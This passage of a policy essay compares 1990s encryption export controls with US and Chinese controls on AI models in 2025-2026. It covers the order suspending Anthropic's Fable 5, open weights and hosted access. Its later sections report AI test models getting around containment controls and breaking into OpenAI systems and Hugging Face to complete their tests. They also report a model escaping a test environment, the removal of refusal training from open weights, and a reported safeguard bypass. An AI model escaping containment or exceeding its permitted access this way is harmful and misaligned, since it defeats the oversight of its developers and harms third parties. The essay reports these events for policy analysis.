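But industry had been complaining since at least 1992, so its opposition alone does not explain why the government gave way when it did. Foreign competition made the complaint more persuasive. A committee advising the President on encryption exports reported in 1998 that for many business customers security was "a checklist item, and its absence is a deal breaker". Reinsch concluded that if foreigners were going to buy encryption anyway, it was better that they bought an American product, which the government had examined, than an Israeli or Russian one it knew nothing about. Even an intelligence agency could accept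 that argument. The National Research Council had made a similar case for allowing exports of DES.

Stewart Baker, formerly the NSA's chief lawyer, thinks nobody examined the commercial argument closely. Companies might have sold escrowed products in Turkey if Turkish organisations had held the keys under Turkish court orders. But companies said this would not work, and "nobody relies on NSA for market studies". The argument's success shows how much influence the companies had, but not necessarily that they were right about foreign customers.

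The court cases probably influenced the rules on source code more than the rules on products. McConnell said that the policy papers sent to the President never treated the cases as relevant to key escrow, and no court ruling explains why insurers were allowed strong encryption before drug manufacturers were. But the January 2000 exemption for source code dealt with exactly what Bernstein, Karn and Junger were suing over, and it came two months before the government was due to defend the old rule in front of a larger panel of judges. The bureau said the exemption was "in part" meant to take account of open-source software development, and it may also have wanted to avoid a defeat in court.

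Congress's influence is difficult to separate from that of industry, which did much of its lobbying there. Pednekar-Magal and Shields argued in an earlier study that the White House retreated because Congress would otherwise have passed the SAFE bill. Jarvis and Martin are not convinced, and the committees produced contradictory versions of the bill, which suggests that it was far from certain to pass. But a bill can push an administration to compromise without becoming law, especially if it is reintroduced in each new Congress.

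The spread of cryptographic knowledge helped end the controls slowly, and mostly by contributing to the other causes. Denning thought that PGP had "no impact at all" on the decision to give up escrow, since so few people used it. Baker recalled that the NSA had worried about large companies rather than amateurs and small firms, which it expected to make mistakes it could exploit. But without published ciphers and trained cryptographers abroad, foreign manufacturers would have had much less to sell, and American companies would have had a weaker case against the controls.

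### Access by other means

Governments still wanted to read encrypted messages. Jarvis and Martin suggest that the NSA may have put more effort into secret methods after losing the public argument. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported, from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had engineered a weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in an international standard. Encryption programs use such generators to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. RSA's software library used Dual_EC_DRBG by default.

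Governments also began openly demanding access again. In 2016 the FBI went to court to make Apple help it unlock a terrorist's iPhone, then reportedly got in with a third party's help before a judge settled the question. British officials suggested that messaging companies could silently add an official to an encrypted chat. Others proposed that phones compare their owners' pictures with a list of known child abuse images, before or without encryption, and report matches to the police. Companies and civil rights groups argued, much as critics had in 1997, that any such mechanism would create a weakness and that someone would eventually misuse it.

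Dempsey pointed out that in the 1990s companies had to persuade the government to lift a restriction, and inaction left it in place. Now strong encryption is already in the products, so inaction favours the companies. Baker agreed that the companies were winning, but expected opinion to shift as people saw more crimes that encryption had helped to hide.

### Whittaker and Bernstein on corporate surveillance

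Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, has criticised the settlement for a different reason. In a 2024 talk, which Bernstein quotes at length on the cr.yp.to blog, she granted that the 1999 liberalisation was a win "at least in a narrow sense", but argued that its legacy was "to trade privacy for encryption". Strong encryption made people willing to do business online, and the companies that served them built enormous databases about them. She said online commerce and those databases could not have grown as they did if the country had been left with a government-approved cipher with a back door. She also thought the campaigners of the 1990s had seen the government as the only threat.

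Bernstein replied that online commerce was already booming while the controls were in force. He gave Amazon's revenue as an example.

| Year | Amazon's revenue |
|---|---|
| 1996 | $15.75 million |
| 1997 | $147.79 million |
| 1998 | $609.82 million |
| 1999 | $1.64 billion |

Revenue grew about a hundredfold in three years, while most browsers' encryption was weak. Companies had long compiled files on their customers, and credit agencies and marketing firms were using computers to do it by the 1960s. In 2010, when Facebook had half a billion users, reports said it did not encrypt their connections. The 1993 "Cypherpunk's Manifesto" warned against corporations as well as governments, and in 1995 Bernstein's lawyers named high-tech criminals alongside the government as a threat to privacy.

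Bernstein makes the stronger argument about cause. His figures show that online shopping could grow quickly with weak encryption, but not that it would have kept growing for another twenty years as 40-bit keys became trivial to break. Whittaker's criticism is more convincing as a point about what encryption can do. SSL hides a customer's order from eavesdroppers, but the shop has to read the order to fill it, and encryption doesn't limit what the shop does with it afterwards.

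## Export controls on AI models, 2024–2026

The Commerce Department still runs the Export Administration Regulations, which took over commercial encryption at the end of 1996. In January 2025 its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the regulations to the weights of AI models, the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone with enough hardware run a copy. In June 2026 the department told one company that it needed a licence even to let any foreigner use two models that ran on the company's own servers.

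### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt mostly with the chips that train and run AI models. It also added entry 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced models, to the Commerce Department's control list. BIS relied on 2024 assessments by other parts of the government. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence thought AI models could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction.

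The entry applied to models whose training took at least 10^26 arithmetical operations. Suppose a chip does 10^15 operations a second:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^15 operations a second = 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years

Ten thousand such chips working together would need about four months, so the rule concerned only companies with very large data centres. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) traces the figure to an executive order that President Biden issued in 2023, and says the amount of computing is often a good proxy for a model's performance. It is a looser measure than key length, from which an official could calculate how long a search would take. Nobody can tell from 10^26 operations whether a model will be any good at breaking into computers.

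The entry covered only "closed-weight" models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. A company in Chicago might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to a customer in Shanghai, but not to publish them on the Internet, where that customer could download them. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, gives a practical reason for the exemption: nobody can contain the distribution of weights once they have been published. This explains why BIS would not try to control copies that were already public, but it explains less well why a company could publish new weights without asking anyone, when the encryption rule of January 2000 had at least required an email.

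BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* states that the bureau announced the rule's rescission in May 2025 and formalised it in a new rule published on 19 November 2026. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a press release of 13 May 2025 for the announcement, two days before companies had to start complying. The entry stayed in the regulations for the next eighteen months, but BIS declined to enforce it. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) confirms that the November rule removed the controls on weights along with the rest. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) gives a different date in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writing that President Trump rescinded the rule immediately on retaking office, which would mean January 2025.

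### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic, an American AI company, hosts its Claude models and sells access to them over the Internet, so customers get answers but never receive the weights. In June 2026 it released two new Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A few days later, at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees.

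The Commerce Department had used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends to notify a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a rule. BIS had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an official had confirmed that Commerce sent the letter, and Bloomberg published the text four days later. Rozenshtein considers this the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

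Under the order, Anthropic needed a licence to serve a customer in Paris or a French student in Chicago, or to let a French engineer on its own staff use the models. It did not need one for a French citizen with permanent residence in the United States. Rozenshtein explains that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality. An address or bank card may show where a customer lives, but not his citizenship. Within hours Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone. Reddie notes that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Foreigners could still use the company's other models, much as they could once use the weaker edition of Netscape.

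On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Anthropic resume providing Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of "trusted partners", which were major American firms and government agencies, and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use the model again. Lutnick wrote that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Fortune (2026), which quoted a letter that Bloomberg had seen.

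Four days later the department withdrew the licence requirement for both models. The wording quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* expressly covers both exports and foreigners inside the United States. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. Lutnick said the government had used the time to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Fable returned with extra safeguards, and that in late July only approved American institutions could use Mythos. The June licence requirement cannot explain that limit, because the department had already lifted it.

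None of this appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. At a summit lunch that June with Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, President Macron of France warned that a country able to switch off its AI "from one day to the next" would hurt its own companies as well as their foreign customers. Clipper's critics had made a similar argument about sales abroad.

### What the two sides said

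The government acted because somebody had reported a way past Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the source was a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government. Press reports identified the source as Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the method was serious enough to help make a cyber weapon work, and that officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to repair the safeguards or withdraw the model. He accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

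Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. The company had reviewed a demonstration and judged that the method was narrow and had turned up only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Before the release, it had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards with American and British government bodies and private testers, none of whom found a method that worked broadly. Anthropic conceded that someone probably would eventually, since no developer could yet make a model that nobody could trick. It argued that requiring developers to withdraw a model for every narrow failure would stop all new releases across the industry.

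Outsiders cannot tell who was right about how serious the flaw was, because the evidence is not public and both parties had interests to defend. If other models could do the same things, switching off Fable protected very little. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict rival models with comparable abilities, which is hard to reconcile with a general fear of what such models can do. He also reports that the Pentagon had already blacklisted the company and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Still, a government that hears of a dangerous fault from a credible source may reasonably want the product off the market while it investigates, and a hosted model is easy to switch off and restore.

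Anthropic complained that the order followed no transparent process set out in law. Judge Patel had made much the same criticism of encryption licences in 1996. The company did not object to government control as such. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors had found unacceptably dangerous, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

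### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Export law treats remote use of an AI model differently depending on where the user is. To control access by a customer in Paris, the Commerce Department has to argue that someone sent or took the model out of the United States, but the weights stay on the provider's server and only the customer's questions and the model's answers cross the Atlantic. To control access by a foreign student in Chicago, the department has to rely on the "deemed export" rule, which treats the release of technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But the student doesn't see any source code or weights either.

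Letting someone use a model may not count as a release, according to the Harvard Law Review. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to a technology is not a release if it reveals nothing about how the technology works. BIS had also long treated cloud computing, in which customers use programs or processors in someone else's data centre, as a service outside the regulations.

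Commerce could answer that users can extract more from a hosted model than from an ordinary program. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories did this with its models. A foreign company that can copy much of what a model does has arguably received the technology, even if it never saw the weights.

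The deemed-export rule excludes object code, so an American company may give it to a foreigner in Chicago without a licence, even though a programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with slow, difficult work. A piece in the Harvard Law Review argues that, by the same reasoning, the chance of distillation should not make a model's answers count as a release.

This is a good argument about the student but helps little with the customer in Paris. The exclusion applies only inside the United States, so a company that emails controlled object code to France is still exporting it. The company's best argument in the Paris case is that nothing on the control list has left the country. BIS also wrote the exclusion and could presumably rewrite it, but only Congress can change the statute behind it.

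A model's weights are different from its answers. Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review both regard weights as the technology itself, so giving a foreign engineer direct access to them would probably count as a release. That would make the order easiest to defend as applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The order would also have denied access to some of the researchers who could have repaired the safeguards.

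Rozenshtein suggests another argument the government could make. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some equipment and software for cyberattacks is controlled. An answer explaining how to build such equipment or software might therefore be controlled technology, and the provider does release its answers to the user. Harvard Law Review replies that the June letter named the two models but did not mention particular answers or the controlled items they might help to make. Under this theory, a model that reliably refused dangerous requests would export nothing controlled, so the government would have to show that the safeguards were inadequate, which was what the two sides disputed.

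The letter cited legal provisions that did not fit its order well. It cited a regulation on military intelligence users from a short list of countries that includes Russia and China, but the order applied to citizens of every foreign country. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. It argued, among other things, that using a hosted model does not count as receiving a release of it under either the statute or the regulations. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which gave the court little time to consider the question. The government had also changed its encryption rules in the 1990s before an appeals court could issue a lasting ruling.

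The government has since claimed more power over remote access to chips, though not to models. The rule of 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Foreign data centres that already do so must get a licence within 90 days to continue. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to the regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. The law firm thinks it is unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the new rule. If a court accepts that renting out a chip can require a licence, Commerce will find it easier to argue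 that letting someone use a model can too.

### Weights and the First Amendment

Anthropic had not published the weights of either model, so the order did not raise the question Bernstein had brought to court. A rule requiring a licence to publish weights would raise it directly. Courts have not settled whether weights are protected speech.

The argument for protecting weights as speech starts from *Corley*, which treated even code that few people can read as speech. Researchers publish weights so that others can study, test and build on a model, as cryptographers did with source code. But nobody wrote the weights of an AI model, and a person learns next to nothing from reading billions of numbers, whereas a programmer who reads Abelson's square-root program in Lisp learns the method. Most people download weights to run them, and Judge Nelson thought most people used encryption code the same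 way. Judge Fletcher left object code undecided for lack of evidence, so anyone seeking protection for weights in court would benefit from showing how researchers express ideas in them.

Even if weights are speech, the government could restrict them for what they do if the restriction met the test in *Junger* and *Corley*. A developer could object that similar weights are already available elsewhere, so the restriction would prevent little harm. A court following *Junger* could not dismiss that objection as easily as Judge Richey dismissed Karn's.

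For a hosted model, the claim would have to rest on the model's answers. Legion Legaltech argued that Fable and its output are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the President's emergency economic powers. That exemption belongs to a different statute from the one Commerce used. The closest equivalent in the export regulations is an exception for published software, which Anthropic could plausibly have relied on, according to Harvard Law Review. That argument is difficult because Anthropic had let millions of people use Fable without distributing the software to any of them.

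### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three concerned AI, and the proposal would ban the export of six of these and require a licence for the other 17. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the aim was to keep AI safe and under human control, and cited the danger of attacks on infrastructure and government systems, according to the state newspaper Global Times (*China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). ChinaTalk reads several of the entries as mainly a way to protect Chinese companies' intellectual property.

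A large model's core technology would need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations, the figure in the American entry.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations, on measures that include performance, usage, safety and training efficiency.

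No Chinese model released by 20 October had reached the first threshold, and the largest had used about a fifth of the computing it requires, but four models had passed the second threshold. Chinese developers are short of chips and often build models that use only a small part of their parameters for each answer, so a count of operations understates these models' ability. The third condition could cover many more models, because the draft names no ranking body and a place in one narrow top ten might be enough. Separate entries would control models trained on data that the state classes as "core" or "important".

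Core technology includes weights, source code, architecture and training methods. A company's obligations would depend on how the model reaches foreigners. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's analysis *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describe the proposed treatment.

| What a Chinese company does with a covered model | Proposed treatment |
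|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface, from servers in China | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on phones or personal computers | Outside the controls |
| Runs it on the company's own servers abroad | An export, eligible for an automatic licence |
| Releases new weights as open source | Eligible for an automatic licence |
| Gives the weights to a foreign customer to run | An export that needs a licence |

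The draft treats hosted access in the opposite way to the American order of June. A customer in Paris could use a Chinese model on a server in Beijing without anyone needing a licence, because the customer would receive only the model's answers. The Chinese ministries thus settled the question that American lawyers were arguing about in advance, at least for Chinese law.

The draft is harder to interpret on open weights. The controls would not cover weights that are already public, which gives companies a reason to release large models before the rules become final. Officials promised to clear later releases as soon as a company files. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute found it unclear what this would mean in practice. If approval is automatic, the scheme resembles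 the American email rule for encryption source code. But because companies would have to file before each release, officials could turn the scheme into a real licensing system by refusing some of the filings.

One part took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of any of the 40 technologies in advance, including transfers already under way. The duty applies when a company sells a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. ChinaTalk found no such interim system in earlier revisions of the list. It links the foreign-control provision to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but the Chinese government had the deal reversed. The public consultation closed on 15 November, and registration remains compulsory until the revised list takes effect.

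The draft also covers agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, its criteria include whether a system can plan for itself, divide up tasks, coordinate with other agents, use tools and operate a computer, along with technical measures such as the success rate. The draft would ban the export of agent technology for especially sensitive settings, such as defence or core government systems, but would not restrict a product merely because it contained an agent. These entries could cover agent code, the ordinary software that lets a model use tools, even when it is exported without weights. The American measures of 2025 and 2026 described here name chips, weights or particular models, but not agent code.

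### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. It would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely, for instance through a cloud service. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover such use, and WilmerHale notes that BIS had pressed for it. Congress sometimes passes a law only to remove doubt, so the bill does not prove that BIS lacked the power. The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026, and it will lapse if it is not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

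As the two sources describe it, the bill would not restrict the publication of weights or agent code, because someone who downloads a model and runs it on his own computer is not using it remotely. The bill covers remote use only of technology that already needs a licence, and the November rule removed the entry for weights. To control foreigners' use of a hosted model under the bill, Commerce would first have to write a new entry or send another letter.

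## How far open weights and agent code resemble encryption code

Agent code, published weights and hosted models resemble the encryption software of the 1990s to very different degrees. Suppose the Chicago office uses an AI agent to find out why its website is slow. The model selects a log file to read. The agent code, an ordinary program, opens the file and passes the contents to the model, which selects the next step. The office can use a hosted model, or download open weights and run everything on its own machines.

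| | PGP | Agent code | Published weights | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the user gets | A program | A program | A file of numbers | Answers |
| Length in print | Over 6,000 pages for version 5.0 | A few pages or more | Hundreds of millions of pages for a large model | Nothing to print |
| What it needs to run | A personal computer | A personal computer and access to a model | Many specialised chips for a large model | An Internet connection |
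| Who can make one | A skilled programmer | A skilled programmer | A company with thousands of chips | A company with thousands of chips |
| Can the maker withdraw it? | No | No | No | Yes |

### Agent code

Agent code is the closest match to PGP. At its simplest, it is a loop that sends the model a task and a list of tools, runs the command the model outputs, sends back the result, and repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished. A competent programmer can write this in a few pages, about the length of Bernstein's Snuffle. Anyone could print it in a book and scan it abroad, as the PGP volunteers did. The court in *Junger* protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and that reasoning applies to agent code without the difficulties that weights raise.

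Agent code cannot do anything until someone connects it to a model, just as Snuffle could not encrypt anything until someone supplied a hash function. The loop that agent code runs is much the same whether the agent is repairing a website or breaking into one. Banning a particular program would burden many harmless users, and an attacker could write a replacement in days. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Their agent code appeared to come from a framework for security research, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

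### Copying and running weights

Weights are as easy to send abroad as PGP was, though the file is much bigger. Suppose a model has 1.05 trillion parameters and its developer stores each as an 8-bit number:

1.05 trillion parameters × 8 bits = 8.4 trillion bits, or 1.05 terabytes

8.4 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits a second = 8,400 seconds, or about 2.3 hours

Someone with a fast connection could download the model in an afternoon and carry it through an airport on a portable drive, and customs officers would be no more likely to stop it than they were to stop PGP.

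Such a file would be impractical to export on paper. Hexadecimal, the shortest common way to print it, uses two characters for every 8 bits. At 4,000 characters a page, the weights would fill 525 million pages, or about a million volumes like the 12 that PGP Inc. exported. The two men who scanned PGP 5.5 managed about 50 pages an hour. At that pace they would need 10.5 million hours, or about 1,200 years of continuous work. Zimmermann and Karn embarrassed the government by showing that a book and a disk could hold the same program, but nobody could make the same point with a large model's weights.

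A large model is also harder to run than PGP, which worked on an ordinary personal computer. The model has to fit into the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do its arithmetic. If each accelerator has 80 gigabytes, the example model needs 14 of them just to hold its weights. Rounding every parameter to 4 bits cuts this to seven but makes the model somewhat less accurate. Processing users' requests takes additional memory. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, announced in September 2026 that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times. At 8 bits per parameter, their weights alone would need 63 to 125 such accelerators.

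Few people own that much equipment, so most would have to rent it from a cloud company, which a government can regulate. A smuggler in Rotterdam needed no such company to run PGP. But governments have this advantage only with large models. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter and fits easily on one accelerator. If small models gain the capabilities that worry officials in large ones, people will no longer need to rent equipment to use them.

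### Making a model

Zimmermann wrote PGP from published mathematics, and officials had no chance to stop him before he released it. The developer of a leading AI model, by contrast, needs thousands of scarce chips for months, so a government can block the sale of those chips or require tests before the developer releases the model.

People disagree about how much chip controls achieve. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that they delay and degrade China's ability to train advanced models, and wants controls on networks, memory and know-how too. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls have left Chinese companies with less computing power, but notes that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, still produced highly competitive open models, partly because developers keep finding more efficient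 methods. These positions are compatible. The largest Chinese model released by October 2026 had used about a fifth of the computing in the American threshold, which suggests the controls were limiting Chinese developers, though nobody can say how good the model would have been with five times as much.

American officials say Chinese developers also took a shortcut by distilling American models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of doing this on a large scale to build Kimi K3, which it announced on 16 July 2026. But *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), a cybersecurity column, reports that Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance. His doubt is somewhat more credible because OpenAI would benefit if officials blamed its competitors' success on copying.

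Once a developer has published weights, they are about as hard to recall as PGP was after June 1991, and harder to replace with a safer version. PGP's first cipher was insecure, and users moved to version 2.0 because the weakness put their own secrets at risk. If a developer finds that a published model helps with attacks, it can release a safer one, but attackers have good reason to keep using the original.

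Someone who has a model's open weights can also make that model more dangerous. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and Uren cites research from May 2026 showing that people can remove this training from open weights quickly and easily. People also modify open weights for legitimate purposes. Anysphere, the company behind the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, much as foreign programmers built version 2.0 of PGP on Zimmermann's source code. Both kinds of change cost far less than training a model from scratch.

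A developer keeps some influence after publishing a model, because users will want the next one. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that countries adopting Chinese models come to depend on future releases. Most users of a large model cannot train its successor, whereas PGP's users could keep improving the program themselves.

### Hosted models

A hosted model has little in common with PGP because its provider can refuse a request, close an account, fix a fault for every user at once, or switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos in June 2026. Controls on a hosted model can therefore work in ways that controls on published software cannot, at least until someone else releases an equivalent.

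Customers of a hosted model have to trust the provider and, through it, the provider's government, so the Clipper chip is a closer comparison. The owner of a Clipper phone had to accept that two American agencies held his key. A French company using a hosted American model has to send its documents to the provider's computers and hope the US government does not cut off the service. Sharma reports that officials in countries such as Malaysia describe open-weight models as "something you can control". Foreign customers objected to Clipper and key recovery for much the same reason, though a hosted model offers them far more than an encrypted telephone did.

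### How far behind the open models are

In the 1990s the State Department could refuse an export licence even if foreigners could already buy an equivalent product elsewhere. Foreign availability now determines how long it is worth restricting a hosted model. Government evaluators in the United States and Britain have estimated how far the best open models lag behind the best closed ones. The American estimates come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the agency that issued the Clipper standard.

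| Evaluator and date | Open models tested | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai | About 6 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Chinese models released in mid-April | 4 to 7 months, depending on the measure |

National Law Review reports the American figures and Uren the British one. The British institute compared the April models with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5. Kimi K3 came out too late for that comparison. It placed second in the world in one general ranking, third in another, and first in a test of website coding, although Moonshot said it still trailed the most powerful closed models. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July.

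If a hosted model can do something dangerous in July, then with a lag of four to seven months, anyone may be able to download a model with a similar ability between November and February. Restricting the hosted model can delay wide access by about that long, which might give software companies enough time to repair the flaws the model can find. An article in Lawfare goes further and calls it a fallacy that the United States can stay ahead by denying its best models to rivals.

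An average gap of six months can hide a longer gap in a particular skill, such as breaking into computers. Most comparisons also leave out models that developers keep for their own use, so the gap between the best open model and the best model in existence is probably longer than estimated.

Still, this is firmer evidence of foreign availability than critics had in the 1990s. The people who counted foreign encryption products had mostly seen only brochures, whereas anyone with the hardware can download GLM-5.2 and test it.

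The United States is also much weaker in open models than it was in software in the 1990s, when its companies dominated the market. By mid-2026 about 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face were based on Alibaba's Qwen family, according to National Law Review. An American export control on weights would not affect Qwen. The Chinese government could hold back future versions under its draft controls, but not the weights that are already public.

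Even Americans use these models heavily. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), a later column, describes a congressional report on the subject. In August 2026, 60 per cent of the requests that Americans sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That share is measured by the amount of text. It is not a market share, because OpenRouter's figures miss companies that run open models on their own machines, according to the report, and must also miss those that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

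### Attack and defence

Encryption mainly kept information from governments. A criminal with PGP could hide his plans from the police, but the program did not help him make a bomb or break into a bank. A capable AI model might help him do either. This difference gives supporters of controls their best reason for thinking that the outcome of the 1990s should not decide whether to control AI code and weights.

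A model's danger depends on what its user could already do without it. *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, a Just Security article written soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model, calls this marginal risk. A new open model adds little to the abilities of an intelligence agency that already has a better closed one. It could matter a great deal to a small group with nothing comparable, particularly if it could help design a biological weapon.

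Demonstrations are not always good evidence of marginal risk. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit organisation, asked a Chinese open-weight model without its safeguards how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) uses this as an example of the danger, but does not say whether the answer was correct or went beyond what a biologist could find in a library. The demonstration therefore shows that the safeguards were gone, but not how much the model would help.

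Defenders gain from capable models too. A company can use one to search its own software for flaws before an attacker does, or to read thousands of log entries after a break-in. Encryption software mostly helped defenders because it only protected information, whereas releasing an AI model may help both sides. Which side gains more depends on who finds flaws faster and how quickly owners repair them. Nobody has measured this well enough to say which side the release of a given model will help more.

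### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack of July 2026 shows what capable agents can do and how open weights can help a victim. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit flaws in software, with some of their safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the Internet. They broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and then into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the models were trying to complete their tests.

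The agents entered Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset, which exploited two flaws in the company's data-processing software to run code on one of its machines. They then gained wider control of that machine, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread to several internal groups of computers over a weekend. They reached a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models or datasets on its site.

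The company's own AI system helped to detect the break-in. Its engineers first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events with leading hosted models. This meant submitting the attackers' commands and code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish the victim of an attack from an attacker. The engineers switched to GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company during the analysis.

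When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it did not know which model had attacked it and thought it might have been an open-weight one. The attacker turned out to be two closed models, which Axios identifies as GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. OpenAI said the research model was mainly responsible. In an update on its incident page, OpenAI (2026) added that it had never intended to release that model and had since deactivated and encrypted it.

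To prevent this attack, officials would have needed rules about how developers isolate dangerous models during testing. A ban on open weights would not have prevented it, and a licence requirement for foreign customers would not have applied, since no customer was involved. A review before release would have missed a model that its developer never meant to release, and such a review might well include the sort of test that went wrong.

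The attack does not show that open weights are safe either. Uren expects open-weight models to be capable of similar hacking before long, and their users will not need a developer to reduce the safeguards for them. MacCarthy cites researchers who say Kimi K3 has also escaped from a test environment, although it did not break into anyone else's systems. One successful investigation with GLM-5.2 is a small sample. Hugging Face said that its experience was no argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it.

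### Who would obey a ban

The usual objection to banning an open model is that only law-abiding people would obey. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would be porous, because people could obtain the weights through theft or intermediaries, as they have done with chips. Developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would end open access in any ordinary sense. Export controls also wouldn't stop Americans from misusing a model at home. PGP's history supports the points about porous controls and domestic misuse.

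MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks this objection would also count against bans on guns and child pornography, which some criminals ignore. He argues that people who want weights need somewhere to download them and somewhere to run them. Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft provide these services, and American law applies to all four. He considers a general ban on open models a terrible idea and would forbid only those that had failed a safety assessment. He would rely on cooperation with China and other governments to deal with offshore services.

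The RSA patent is a small test of MacCarthy's argument. When Jim Bidzos pressed American hosts to delete PGP, Americans kept downloading it from abroad. Pressure on American hosts probably wouldn't remove a popular set of weights from the Internet either. But PGP's users needed nothing from a host after the download, whereas most people who want to use a trillion-parameter model must also rent the machines to run it. His argument is therefore much stronger for running large models than for downloading them.

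A hosting ban could greatly affect ordinary companies. Airbnb uses Qwen for its customer service agent, and would presumably switch to another model if its suppliers could no longer offer Qwen and its lawyers advised against running it privately. The export controls of the 1990s affected ordinary users in much the same way.

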